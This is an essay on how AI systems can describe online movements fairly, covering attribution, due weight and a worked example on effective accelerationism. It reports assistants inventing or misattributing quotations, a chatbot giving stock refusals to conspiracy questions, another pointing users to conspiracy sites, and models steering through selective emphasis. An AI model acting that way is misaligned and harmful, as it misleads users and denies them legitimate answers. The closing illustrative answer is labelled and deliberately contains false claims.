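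It is easy to imply by accident that a movement's views led to someone's actions. "Slowpath organisers call app stores reckless, and in March someone smashed a phone shop's window" suggests that the criticism led to the vandalism. Unless a source makes that connection, the two facts don't belong in the same sentence.

The rule is a poor fit for counting. If an assistant sorts the posts of 200 authors and reports that 45% support a proposal, that figure appears in no published source. Wikipedia allows simple calculations, but deciding whether a post supports the proposal takes judgement. An encyclopedia has good reason to forbid such judgements, since readers can't question the anonymous editor who made them. Someone who asks an assistant to summarise posts has requested this judgement and can ask how the assistant made it. Counting therefore seems fine as long as the assistant says which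 posts it counted and how it sorted them.

### Jokes, pseudonyms and deleted posts

Assistants can miss jokes even when the source is openly comic. In the EBU and BBC study, Gemini answered a question about whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute by quoting a satirical Radio France segment without mentioning that it was satire. Perplexity relied partly on a satirical column to explain why people hate Tesla. Jokes among a movement's adherents are harder to recognize, because they aren't labeled as jokes and some are half serious.

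If a post might be a joke, an assistant can check whether its author has said the same thing plainly elsewhere, perhaps in an interview or a long essay. It can also help to look at how other adherents replied and whether anyone acted on the post. If this evidence doesn't settle the question, the assistant can report that the person posted the words and that it is unclear whether they meant them. It shouldn't assume that a joke is harmless, since people sometimes present a sincere view as a joke so that they can disown it later.

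An assistant should refer to a pseudonymous author by their pseudonym, as in "an account called Slowpath Sam wrote". An account that has published under one pseudonym for years can be as identifiable as any other author. The assistant should give the person's legal name only if the person or solid reporting has made it public and it matters to the question. It also shouldn't assume that one account is one person, since a person can run several accounts and a group can share one.

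If a post has been deleted, an archived copy shows that the account published it but not that the author still agrees with it. People delete posts because they changed their minds, were being harassed by strangers, or delete everything after a month. "Wrote in a 2025 post, since deleted" is accurate and implies no reason for the deletion. A screenshot is weaker evidence because anyone can fake one. If a post has been edited, the answer should make clear which version it describes.

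Sometimes a post by a private person with a few dozen followers goes viral. Opponents may have done most of the sharing, so the attention is poor evidence that adherents agree with the post. The author's name adds almost nothing to a description of the movement, so an assistant can describe what the post argued without giving the name or handle. It should also paraphrase the post rather than quote it, because anyone can find the account by searching for the exact words. If the post matters mainly because of the reaction to it, the assistant should describe the reaction.

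A description of a movement should include a prominent figure even if other adherents disown her, and it should mention both her role and their objection. For example, a model could write, "Dana Reyes, who started the hashtag, wants app stores closed. Three other organisers have said she doesn't speak for them." Leaving Reyes out would make the movement look more united than it is, and quoting her alone would make her look like its leader. It helps to check what the other organisers rejected, since they may dislike her tactics or her reputation but agree with her about app stores.

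Each of these claims needs the date of its evidence. The EBU and BBC study found assistants naming Francis as the current pope in late May 2025, after his death in April. In another answer, Copilot wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006. An outdated claim about what a movement's adherents think is much harder to notice, because nobody announces when their views change. Writing "in a 2023 essay, he argued" instead of "he argues" avoids most of the problem.

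### How often assistants misattribute

The EBU and BBC study is the largest of these tests to use human judges. Broadcasters from 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%.

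The 31% overstates misattribution in the narrow sense, because it includes answers with no links. Gemini also raises the figure a great deal, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with an average of about 18% for the other three. Each question began by asking the assistant to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, and Gemini often credited that broadcaster without linking to it. The journalists also had a stake in the results, because they were rating the treatment of their own employers' work and the EBU wants regulators to act on the findings.

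Two other figures are more relevant to movements. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them, such as invented or altered words. And 6% of all answers had significant problems separating opinion from fact or attributing opinions accurately. In one of these, Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT" say Viktor Orbán has undermined democratic institutions. SVT, Sweden's public broadcaster, had reported the criticism, not made it. In the same way, a model could easily credit a journalist with the views of a movement's adherents or opponents when the journalist had only quoted them.

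Later tests of cited research reports also found many errors, though the rates vary widely. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to research questions on the web and write reports with links. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the linked page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. A reader who checked only that a link opened an article on the right topic would miss most of these failures.

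The scoring was strict. A second model checked the claims and failed any that the page left uncertain. The method also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the unlinked sentences before it, though the model that wrote them may not have meant the link to cover them all. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports citation accuracy between 78% and 94% on one benchmark, while the best system on another scored only 65% for citation quality. An error rate is therefore worth quoting only with the test that produced it.

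Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4. They attribute the drop to models mixing up facts from different pages as the pages accumulate. If so, an assistant describing a movement should probably record who said what as it reads each page instead of reconstructing it at the end.

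Models do much worse when they name an author from memory. Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 11 models who had written each of several thousand quotations. The best model was right 27% of the time on one set of quotations and 23% on the other. Accuracy rose with the author's fame, and most people who post about a movement are far less famous than the people in a collection of quotations. Nearly all the models were most accurate for White authors, even though the researchers had matched the groups for fame. A description from memory may therefore leave out some adherents' contributions more than others'.

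Berman and colleagues also asked for the context of each quotation without asking who wrote it. When the prompt didn't include the author's name, GPT-5.1 named nobody for 47% to 64% of the quotations in the first set, depending on the author's race and sex; when it did, the model failed to give the right name less than 5% of the time. So an assistant should have the source in its context before it attributes a quotation, and this advice doesn't obviously change for newer models.

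*Adventures With AI*, published by The Nation in 2026, describes what can happen when an assistant doesn't have the source. Jon Wiener, a contributing editor at the magazine, had saved a quotation about protesters in Minnesota without noting who said it, so he asked Gemini. It named Bruce Springsteen, then Senator Bernie Sanders, the writer Naomi Klein, and Ezra Levin, who helps run the protest group Indivisible, dropping each name when Wiener questioned it. Later it named Klein again, citing a different event, and then denied that a rally Wiener had watched online had taken place.

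All four are well-known people who would plausibly have said something like it. This is only one conversation, but a model asked about a movement could make a similar guess and credit a little-known follower's idea to the movement's most famous figure.

Copilot told Wiener that there was no record of the quotation anywhere, which no search could establish. Claude said it couldn't find the quotation and suggested that it might be a paraphrase, a social media post or something an AI had made up. Models should follow Claude's example because it keeps "I didn't find it" separate from "it doesn't exist". Perplexity confused the two in the EBU and BBC study. It found nothing about Musk's gesture on the website of Georgia's public broadcaster and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute".

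### When to leave the attribution out

Naming a source in every sentence makes an answer tiring to read and can cast doubt on plain facts. For example, "According to historians, the Occupy protests took place in 2011" makes the date sound disputed.

Models should attribute opinions, disputed facts, figures that depend on how someone collected them, and anything that could harm a person's reputation, because readers would want to know the source. Other facts don't need a named source, though a model can add a link if the reader might want one. Leaving out a needed attribution is worse than adding an unnecessary one. In the EBU and BBC study, for example, Copilot presented the White House's explanation of how it calculated its tariffs as fact, although several economists had refuted it.

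Where attribution is needed, one phrase, such as "in three essays from 2025, the organisers argue", can cover a whole paragraph. "Wrote" and "said" are neutral, while "claimed" suggests the writer doubts the speaker and "admitted" suggests the speaker did something wrong.

Specific wording may make an answer more convincing. *Generics in science communication*, a 2026 study, found that people rated scientific conclusions written in the past tense as more credible than generic ones, but also thought the past-tense conclusions applied less widely. Both effects would be welcome in a claim about a movement. The study didn't test attribution, so it is only indirect evidence that readers won't take specific wording as a sign of doubt.

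A short description of Slowpath could read: "Slowpath is a name some people online use for the view that new apps should reach the public more slowly. In a 2026 survey of 1,000 people who use the name, 46% wanted the government to license apps. Among organisers and regular posters, 90% did." The percentages need a source because they depend on whom the pollster asked and when, but the opening sentence doesn't because nobody disputes it.

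## Being fair to members, critics and people affected

A description can attribute every claim correctly and still be unfair. An assistant could quote only the most foolish things ten Slowpath organisers have said, with dates and links. Or it could describe the same organisers warmly and leave out the app developers who received threats during one of their campaigns.

To be fair to a movement's adherents, an assistant should describe their views and reasons in terms they would accept. It should also report critics' serious objections along with the reasoning behind them. "Critics argue that licence fees would drive out small developers" gives readers a claim they can assess, while "critics call Slowpath elitist" does not. To be fair to the people a movement affects, such as those its adherents harass or spread false claims about, the assistant should state established facts plainly, even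 if adherents dispute them.

An assistant should apply these standards to movements of any political leaning, but the descriptions may differ a lot. If one movement's adherents have killed people and another's haven't, only the first movement's description should mention killings. To check for a double standard, a writer can imagine a movement with the opposite politics and the same record, and ask whether they would describe it with the same verbs and mention the violence as early.

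### What developers have published

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists how the company wants Claude to behave on its own platforms. Claude should avoid volunteering political opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also be capable of "describing each side's views in ways that side would recognize and support". Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude has similar defaults, and adds that they don't excuse false balance or vagueness where the evidence is clear.

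OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document about how the company's models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to make the best case for the various positions and to divide its attention among them "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". The model should avoid subjective terms unless quoting or citing someone. It can explain that a theory has no factual support, but it shouldn't offer blanket condemnation.

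One example in that version is close to describing a movement. A user asks what a jirga is. The approved answer explains that it is a traditional council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan, that local people trust its decisions, and that some of its rulings have been criticized for conflicting with national law or human rights standards. The rejected answer calls it a tribal council that modern courts should probably replace, but gives no reasons, so the reader doesn't learn what critics object to.

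OpenAI has since revised the Spec several times. An August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to the *Model Release Notes*. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the latest version on 29 October 2026. According to a Taiwanese news report, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), this version reorganises the rules around five values but keeps objectivity as a strong default. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), is that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't help with difficult cases. Some older examples have the same weakness. For example, the 2025 version illustrates false neutrality with the question of whether tall people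 should be allowed to play sports.

Users and developers can override the objectivity default only by asking explicitly. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that this keeps any change of stance visible. So a user whose earlier chats suggest sympathy for a movement should get the same description as anyone else, unless they ask for a partisan one. A company that builds a product on the model can also tell it to argue for one side, and OpenAI acknowledges that people using the product may not know this. Anthropic likewise doesn't require companies that build on its models to follow its even-handedness guidance. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages (instructions the model receives before the conversation starts) to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT.

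xAI, which develops Grok, published some of that model's instructions in 2025. They told Grok to look for sources representing all parties and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. For a small movement, this could lead the model to discount the only outsiders who have interviewed any adherents.

These rules describe what developers are aiming for, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

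In the US, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" covers factual accuracy and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put these principles into contracts and to update their procurement policies by March 2026. The order doesn't regulate what companies offer the public. Its example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, so supporters of those policies are unlikely to consider the order itself neutral.

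### Due weight depends on the question

Due weight means giving each view space in proportion to its support in good evidence. False balance means presenting views as equals when their support is very unequal. OpenAI's rule refers to both acceptance and evidence, and for a movement these can conflict. For example, nearly everyone in the chemtrail movement accepts that aircraft are secretly spraying harmful substances, but no good evidence supports this.

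An assistant can usually resolve the conflict by working out which question the user asked:

- "What do they believe?" is about adherents, so the number who hold each view should determine the space it gets. In the Slowpath survey, 46% wanted the government to license apps, so the answer should report a split.
- "Are they right that licensing would make apps safer?" is about evidence. If five good studies found no effect and one found a small benefit, the answer should mostly report no effect, even if every adherent expects a large one.
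- "Should the government license apps?" is partly about values. The assistant can report the evidence on safety and cost, then explain why people who accept the same evidence still disagree.

Counting the people on each side is a poor way to judge claims about harm. Suppose forty adherents deny that anyone threatened app developers during a Slowpath campaign, but two developers kept the threatening messages. If the messages are genuine, the threats happened. The denials are still worth mentioning, but a model shouldn't present the threats as a matter of opinion.

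### An audit of conspiracy answers

Chatbots have handled false claims inconsistently. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger et al., 2026) tested seven chatbots on nine conspiracy theories in late 2024. Five were long-standing, such as chemtrails, and four concerned recent news, such as the false claim that Haitian immigrants in the US were eating household pets. The researchers posed as a "casually curious" user and asked 5 to 15 questions about each theory. Some were neutral ("What are chemtrails?"), while others assumed the theory was true ("Why are chemtrails so harmful?"). The researchers coded roughly 630 answers for features such as factual rebuttals, disapproval and "bothsidesing", which meant presenting conspiracy claims as equal to well-sourced information.

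The chatbots generally described the theory, called it a conspiracy theory and countered it with facts. Perplexity did this most consistently. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave stock refusals to 36 questions. Grok-2 Mini's "Fun Mode" joked about whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election and left the answer open. It also directed people who asked about the 9/11 attacks to websites that promote the conspiracy theory. The wording of the questions made little difference. Chatbots countered the theory in 78% of answers to leading questions and 73% of answers to neutral ones.

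The topic of the question mattered more. Chatbots disapproved most often of questions about Haitian immigrants and the "Great Replacement", a racist theory about white populations, but they pointed users to reliable sources less often on these topics than on most others. Someone who had just heard one of these claims might be scolded without being given a way to check the facts. When users asked questions blaming Israel for 9/11, even Fun Mode did not present both sides.

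FitzGerald and colleagues infer that companies design safeguards selectively, with particular attention to answers that could look racist. But they couldn't inspect the safeguards, and the two people who coded the answers agreed less about disapproval than about any other feature.

On the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the chatbots were largely non-committal and often presented both sides. The researchers treat this as a weakness, though they acknowledge that real questions remain. Some of the hedging may have been justified. The Warren Commission found that Lee Harvey Oswald acted alone, but a US House committee concluded in 1979 that there had probably been a conspiracy. A scientific panel later rejected the sound recording that the committee had relied on heavily. An answer can explain this history without creating false balance, as long as it doesn't treat every theory about the CIA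 or the Mafia as equally plausible.

Newer models have replaced all seven chatbots, so these results are weak evidence about current ones. The study's main recommendation is less dated. FitzGerald and colleagues advise against simply adding topics to a blacklist, because new theories appear too quickly, and suggest training chatbots to recognise conspiratorial ways of asking questions. Similarly, a rule about how to handle false claims can cover a movement that is too new to be on a list of notorious ones.

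It is less clear how firmly a chatbot should correct people. The study's preprint, *Just Asking Questions* by FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025), says that a refusal might send a user to a less careful chatbot and that blunt corrections could entrench a belief, although researchers now dispute this "backfire effect". It also cites an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which long conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in particular conspiracy theories by around 20%, and the effect lasted more than two months. This suggests that patient, detailed answers can help, but people who ask what a movement believes aren't necessarily asking the assistant to change anyone's mind.

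### Four difficult cases

When a movement's central claim is false, a description should correct it and also give the adherents' reasons for believing it. "Some people think planes spray secret chemicals, while officials deny it" is unfair to readers because it makes the matter sound open. "Chemtrail believers are paranoid and don't understand clouds" is unfair to adherents and leaves out their reasons. A better answer is: "People in the chemtrail movement believe that the trails behind aircraft contain harmful chemicals released in secret. They often point out that some trails last for hours. The trails are mostly ice crystals, which last longer in cold, humid air, and there is no good evidence of a secret spraying programme." This answer corrects the claim in one sentence and addresses the reason adherents give.

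**A few adherents have committed violence.** An assistant describing incels could write: "Some men who identified as incels have committed mass killings. Most incels have not been violent, but some approve of violence. In a 2025 survey of 561 incels in Britain and the United States, a quarter thought violence against people who harm incels was sometimes or often justified." It would be worse to write "Incels are terrorists", which blames thousands of people for what a few did, or "Incels are lonely men whom the media has demonised", which leaves out the victims. The survey is useful because it separates approving of violence from committing it. Without such a survey, the assistant could report the attacks and how prominent adherents reacted, but not how common approval is.

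**Many members consider a common name a slur.** Some feminists believe that sex, rather than gender identity, should determine who can use women's refuges and compete in women's sports. They often call themselves gender-critical. Many opponents call them TERFs, short for "trans-exclusionary radical feminists", a name that many gender-critical feminists consider a slur. "TERFs are bigots who hate trans women" uses the opponents' name and presents their judgment as fact. "Women's rights campaigners are resisting gender ideology" does the same for the other side. A more balanced answer is: "Gender-critical feminists believe that access to some women's services and sports should depend on sex. Critics, some of whom call them TERFs, argue that this would exclude trans women from services they need. Many gender-critical feminists consider 'TERF' a slur, and some critics consider 'gender-critical'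 a euphemism."

Adherents have a strong claim to choose their own name, but an assistant should describe their aims accurately even when they object. If a group campaigns to keep trans women out of women's refuges, the assistant should say so, even if the group prefers to talk about "protecting spaces".

**The movement hides its aims behind jokes.** In 2017, HuffPost published a style guide from The Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website. According to the guide, newcomers shouldn't be able to tell whether the site's writers were joking. An assistant that describes the site's memes as "edgy humour" repeats its cover story. It would also be wrong to call everyone who shares the memes a neo-Nazi, because the tactic relies on some people sharing them without understanding the aim. The assistant could write: "The site presents much of its antisemitism as humour, but its own style guide shows that the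 ambiguity is deliberate. Some people who share its memes may not know where they came from."

Most movements have no leaked guide. For those, an assistant can describe who the jokes target and what the people telling the jokes have done, then add that their aims are unclear.

### "Extremist", "cult" and similar words

Words like "extremist" combine a factual claim with a condemnation. An assistant can use one in its own voice if it has a clear definition, has evidence that the group meets it, and would use the same word for any other group that did. These conditions are hard to meet for a whole diffuse movement, whose adherents may have little in common. Definitions also vary, which is why Nikolaev and Mattheis used three when they searched training data for extremist speech. It is often more informative to leave the word out and give the evidence, for example by writing "he called for the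 killing of judges" instead of "he is an extremist".

"Cult" usually implies a leader with a lot of control over members' lives, so it rarely fits a leaderless movement, though it might fit a group within one. If former members say the group's leader cut them off from their families, the assistant should include that and attribute it to them. When a prominent critic has used the word "cult", the assistant should attribute it and give the critic's reasons. If opponents use it only as an insult, a general description can leave it out. But if a user asks "Is this a cult?", the assistant should say directly which features of a cult the group has and which it lacks.

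The label "conspiracy theory" doesn't show that a theory is false, so it needs more explanation than people often give it. FitzGerald and colleagues quote a common definition of a conspiracy theory as an attempt to explain events through the schemes of powerful people who conceal their role. An early, correct account of Watergate would have met that definition. If a theory is false, the assistant should say so and explain how people know.

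Scare quotes can also imply a judgment. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts putting a user's phrasing in scare quotes as a form of "user invalidation", one of its five kinds of political bias. Calling adherents "so-called researchers" is unfair in the same way. If their research is poor, the assistant can explain what is wrong with it.

### Movements about AI

Developers have a stake in how their models describe movements about AI. Effective accelerationists want the industry to move faster, while campaigners for a pause want to stop much of its work. Several of Anthropic's founders and early investors had links to effective altruism, and OpenAI has received investment from the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen, a prominent supporter of accelerationism. These ties don't show that any particular description is slanted, and a company worried about seeming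 biased could even be too harsh on a movement it has ties to.

OpenAI's Spec covers the most obvious conflict of interest. If a user asks for a critique of OpenAI, the model should write one, and refusing because OpenAI made the model counts as a violation. The Spec also prohibits steering users through selective emphasis, which is much harder to detect. For example, a model might mention the benefits of AI every time it describes pause campaigners, but rarely mention the risks when it describes accelerationists. Each answer could be accurate, and someone would have to compare many of them to see the pattern.

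Disclosing an assistant's conflict of interest can help a little. An assistant describing a movement to pause AI development could write, "Anthropic, which made me, develops the kind of AI that this movement wants to pause." This gives the reader a reason to check the answer, but doesn't show which parts might be slanted, or in which direction. The disclosure makes sense when someone asks whether the movement's criticisms of AI companies are fair, but would be a distraction if they only asked when the movement began.

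Comparing answers from several developers' models is a better check, particularly if the developers have different ties. Agreement between the models is still not conclusive, because they learned from much of the same text and all the developers benefit from selling AI. When a movement opposes the whole AI industry, some of the people judging the description should have no financial stake in that industry.

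### Approximating neutrality

Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no model can be completely neutral, because people disagree about what neutrality is and bias enters through training data, algorithms and interactions with users. Describing a movement requires choosing which name to use, what to put first and which critics to take seriously. If developers don't make these choices deliberately, the training data will mostly determine them.

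But Fisher and colleagues think developers should still aim for neutrality. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways to approximate it. Some, such as declining to respond, presenting several reasonable views or being open about a bias, apply to individual answers. Others apply to a whole AI system or to the range of systems people can choose from.

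These methods have drawbacks. OpenAI's Spec treats refusing to discuss a polarising topic as a kind of agenda, because it implicitly endorses the status quo. Presenting several views can create false balance if one is factually false. A range of models with different leanings helps people who consult more than one, but many people will presumably use only the one they agree with.

Perfect neutrality seems impossible, but some descriptions are still less biased than others. People with very different politics could agree that "Incels are terrorists" is worse than the answer that cites the survey.

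Adherents can help check whether a description is fair, but relying on their approval can reward flattery. If a developer trained a model on ratings from regulars on an incel forum, those raters might well prefer answers that left out the killings, and the model would learn to omit them. Anthropic's phrase "recognize and support" has some of this risk if people apply it to a whole description. It works better as a standard for the part about what adherents believe and why. Critics can check the summary of their objections in the same way, but the established facts should not depend on either side's approval.

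The developer can also ask adherents "Is anything here inaccurate?" instead of "Is this a good description?" Suppose a Slowpath organiser objects to a sentence about threats against app developers. The developer should remove the sentence if she shows that the messages were fake, or correct the attribution if she shows that the sender had nothing to do with Slowpath. If her only complaint is that the sentence makes Slowpath look bad, the developer should keep it.

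## Writing a description of effective accelerationism, step by step

Effective accelerationism has founding texts, famous supporters and public quarrels, but there seems to be no proper survey of its adherents. An assistant asked "What do effective accelerationists believe?" therefore has plenty to read but can't tell how common each belief is. Adherents chose the name themselves and usually shorten it to "e/acc", so the assistant can start with what people who use the name for themselves have written.

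### The founding texts

In May 2022 a pseudonymous Twitter account called Beff Jezos posted "Introducing effective accelerationism". Nadia Asparouhova's *Tech Strikes Back* (The New Atlantis, 2024), a sympathetic history, describes the name as a jab at effective altruism. According to diyhpl.us' *Twitter Spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of a live audio conversation, Jezos said he and a few others had met in such conversations and bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety.

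The main argument is in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, published on 10 July 2022. They call it "quickly put together point-form notes". It runs roughly as follows:

1. Matter tends to arrange itself so that it captures energy and turns it into entropy, or disorder. Life, evolution and intelligence are results of this tendency.
2. Companies and states are larger organisms made of people. Under capitalism they compete for resources, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence.
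3. Such a system adapts faster when its parts vary more. The notes cite Fisher's theorem, which links the rate at which a population's average fitness rises to the variance in fitness.
4. Central control reduces variety, and no regulator can predict a system this complex.
5. People should therefore let markets find uses for new technology, and try to speed the whole process up.

The weakest step in the argument is the last, which goes from how the universe behaves to what people should do. In a comment under the notes, a reader imagines a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her nutrients return to the soil. The argument also applies Fisher's theorem, which is about natural selection, to companies by analogy.

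An assistant can describe the movement without settling any of this, but it shouldn't assume that adherents reached their views through the physics. A commenter on *The slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, found the physics the most substantial part of Jezos's writing and thought it "too deep for most of his camp followers".

In December 2023 Forbes identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, founder of the AI hardware company Extropic (Fortune, 2023). Verdon hadn't wanted this, but he posted a photo under his real name the next day and now appears in public under both names, so an assistant can use either. It has no reason to look for bayeslord's legal name. It should avoid calling Verdon "the founder" of e/acc, because the notes refer readers to "the original post by Swarthy" and Studio Dirt reports that e/acc calls itself leaderless, though Jezos is its most recognisable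 figure.

### Andreessen and the other accelerationists

Marc Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* describes it as stating a position already popular with tech executives and with posters like Jezos, whom Andreessen named a "patron saint" of techno-optimism. Andreessen also added "e/acc" to his profile. The manifesto shows what he thinks, but he wrote it more than a year after the founding texts and called his position techno-optimism rather than effective accelerationism.

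The word "accelerationism" is older than effective accelerationism. The British philosopher Nick Land treated capitalism as a force that remakes society and should be intensified, while some writers on the left wanted to speed up parts of capitalism to get beyond it. Benjamin Noys, the critic who coined the term, recalls in e-flux (2025) "a brief age of manifestos" and anti-manifestos.

Jezos and bayeslord credit Land in a footnote with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. That shows what two authors borrowed, but most people with "e/acc" in their profiles may never have read him. Some writers in the older accelerationist tradition don't want the connection. In *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), Xenogothic, a blogger from that tradition, dismisses e/acc as "a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism".

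The word has a third use, which is much more dangerous to confuse with e/acc. Neo-Nazi accelerationists want to make society collapse, often through violence. GNET's *From Active Clubs to ‘Acceleration Clubs’* (2026), published in November, is about them, and a search for recent news of "accelerationists" can easily return it first.

### Where the name stands in late 2026

*The slow death of the accelerationist* says the movement peaked in the summer of 2024 and calls it "for the most part, dead". It argues that excitement about AI stopped setting anyone apart once everybody agreed that AI mattered. A commenter suggests instead that e/acc faded because it largely got what it wanted, a tech industry free of regulation. Neither writer counted anything, so their accounts show how the movement looks to two people who follow the subject.

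Verdon still argues for e/acc. He defended it in a debate with Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Andreessen's firm, a16z, reposted the debate in April 2026 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* In July, the physicist Steve Hsu interviewed Verdon for *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*.

Views like e/acc's have also spread to many people who don't use the name. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected over 10,000 tweets from a wave of attacks on AI safety advocates that September. He traced much of the wave to accounts with ties to industry lobbying groups, Andreessen's firm and the White House, along with commentators who had no known industry ties. Many of the posts argued for leaving AI unregulated.

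Whether e/acc is shrinking depends on who counts as an adherent. It probably is if only people who use the name count, but it may be larger than ever if everyone who wants AI left alone counts.

### Where people who use the label disagree

Adherents differ on what they want to accelerate. The 2022 notes favour the growth of civilisation and intelligence, which they tie to capturing ever more energy. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good*, whose writer accepts the label, describes e/acc as mostly about AI at the moment but "really" about biotechnology, nanotechnology, mind uploading and space as well. An anonymous poster quoted by Asparouhova advises people to "just build", whether that means "a family, a startup, a spaceship" or something else. These positions are compatible, but someone who joined for the third might have no opinion about artificial general intelligence.

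A summary is most likely to go wrong on the dispute over human survival. In a founding text, Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds needn't run on brains. Yet even there, they attribute post-humanism to only some adherents. Their next point begins "Parts of e/acc (e.g. Beff) consider ourselves post-humanists", and adds that intelligence will have to move out of biology to reach the stars.

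It also doesn't follow that post-humanists want people to die. According to Asparouhova, both founders have repeatedly supported work to align AI with human welfare, and bayeslord wrote that "reliability engineering is valuable work". A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* reports Jezos's view that a murderous AI is unlikely because a world with less consciousness would be worth less. That is a poor reason to think it unlikely, but someone who holds this view isn't indifferent to people dying.

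Outsiders find it hard to tell how many adherents share Jezos's view. In *What is up with e/acc?*, a LessWrong commenter writes that many adherents see AI as humanity's successor, then narrows the claim to what the evidence supports: "Well, Beff at least seems to be."

The notes argue against "top-down control" and over-regulation but support the idea of many small states competing for members. The Turing Church writer is "a radical libertarian at heart" but more moderate in practice. In a debate, Connor Leahy, who expects disaster from uncontrolled AI, pressed Jezos about policy and better institutions. *My thoughts on the Beff Jezos Connor Leahy debate* quotes Jezos as replying "we should do all that", though he thought it "far too early". Writing only that "accelerationists oppose regulation" would omit that his disagreement with regulators here was about timing. Adherents split about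 evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll. The poll reached only people who saw it and chose to answer, but it is a reason not to call e/acc right-wing without more evidence.

Open-source AI is harder to place in the description. Verdon wants developers to publish their AI systems instead of building them in secret, according to *Who is BasedBeffJezos, the leader of the tech elite's e/acc movement?*, Best of AI's summary of the Forbes profile. Verdon's clearest public argument about spreading power is with Buterin, who calls his own position "d/acc", for defensive acceleration, instead of e/acc. In MEXC's account of the debate, Buterin fears that one company or state will control the most powerful AI, while Verdon thinks broad competition spreads power faster than rules can concentrate it.

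An assistant should attribute support for open source to Verdon and leave other adherents out, because they may disagree with him. Andreessen's firm, for instance, has invested in OpenAI, which keeps its strongest models closed, though an investment isn't a statement of belief.

Finally, adherents and observers differ over how much of the movement is a joke. Jezos has admitted that the launch post was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly provocation. In the movement's audio conversations, though, he said he wanted an ideology "where the engineers and builders are heroes", because engineers at large companies had learned to feel ashamed of their work. *On the debate between Jezos and Leahy* describes him as so much more measured in person that it calls this version "Actually Based Beff Jezos". An assistant can treat his argument about markets as sincere, since he has made it in a long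 text and in debates, but it should be more careful about reading any single tweet that way.

### Sorting out the critics

Critics mix reports of what adherents believe with judgements about those beliefs, and an assistant has to separate the two. *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025), a Techdirt article, attributes the slogan "accelerate or die" to the movement. That is a report, and it holds for Jezos, who has written that "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death". The article's charge that e/acc puts a technological imperative above human dignity is a judgement. The article objects in particular to e/acc presenting this imperative as inevitable.

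Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* makes a different charge, that e/acc and effective altruism both give a "thin philosophical veneer" to impulses the industry already had. The charge is about motives, so quotations from the founding texts can't prove or refute it. Evidence that many adherents supported e/acc policies that cost them money would count against it.

Fortune quotes New York Times columnist Ezra Klein's objection that treating so much of society with contempt "will turn people against the politics and policies of growth". Klein is a prominent advocate of building more, so it would be wrong to group him with people who want less technology.

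Mother Jones quotes a Jezos post that begins "Giving money to charity is a waste" and recommends investing in startups instead. An assistant could cite this as evidence of what Jezos posted, but not of what the movement thinks of charity.

A model can also label someone a member of the movement because a source repeats a story about them. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, by Émile Torres, recounts a popular narrative about the 2023 fight over OpenAI's leadership in which Sam Altman "leans accelerationist". A model could misreport this as Altman being an effective accelerationist, or as Torres calling him one.

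### Three answers, written for illustration

Each of these answers the question "What do effective accelerationists believe?" in about 150 words. No model produced them.

*A confident list, written for illustration:*

> Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a philosophy founded by Guillaume Verdon. Its core beliefs are:
>
> - Progress is the law of the universe. Slowing technology down is futile and immoral.
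> - AI is humanity's successor. Accelerationists don't mind if people die out, as long as intelligence spreads to the stars.
> - Governments should not interfere. Free markets will solve any problem that technology causes.
> - All AI should be open source, so that no company or state can control it.
> - AI risk is a myth that "doomers" invented to gain power.
>
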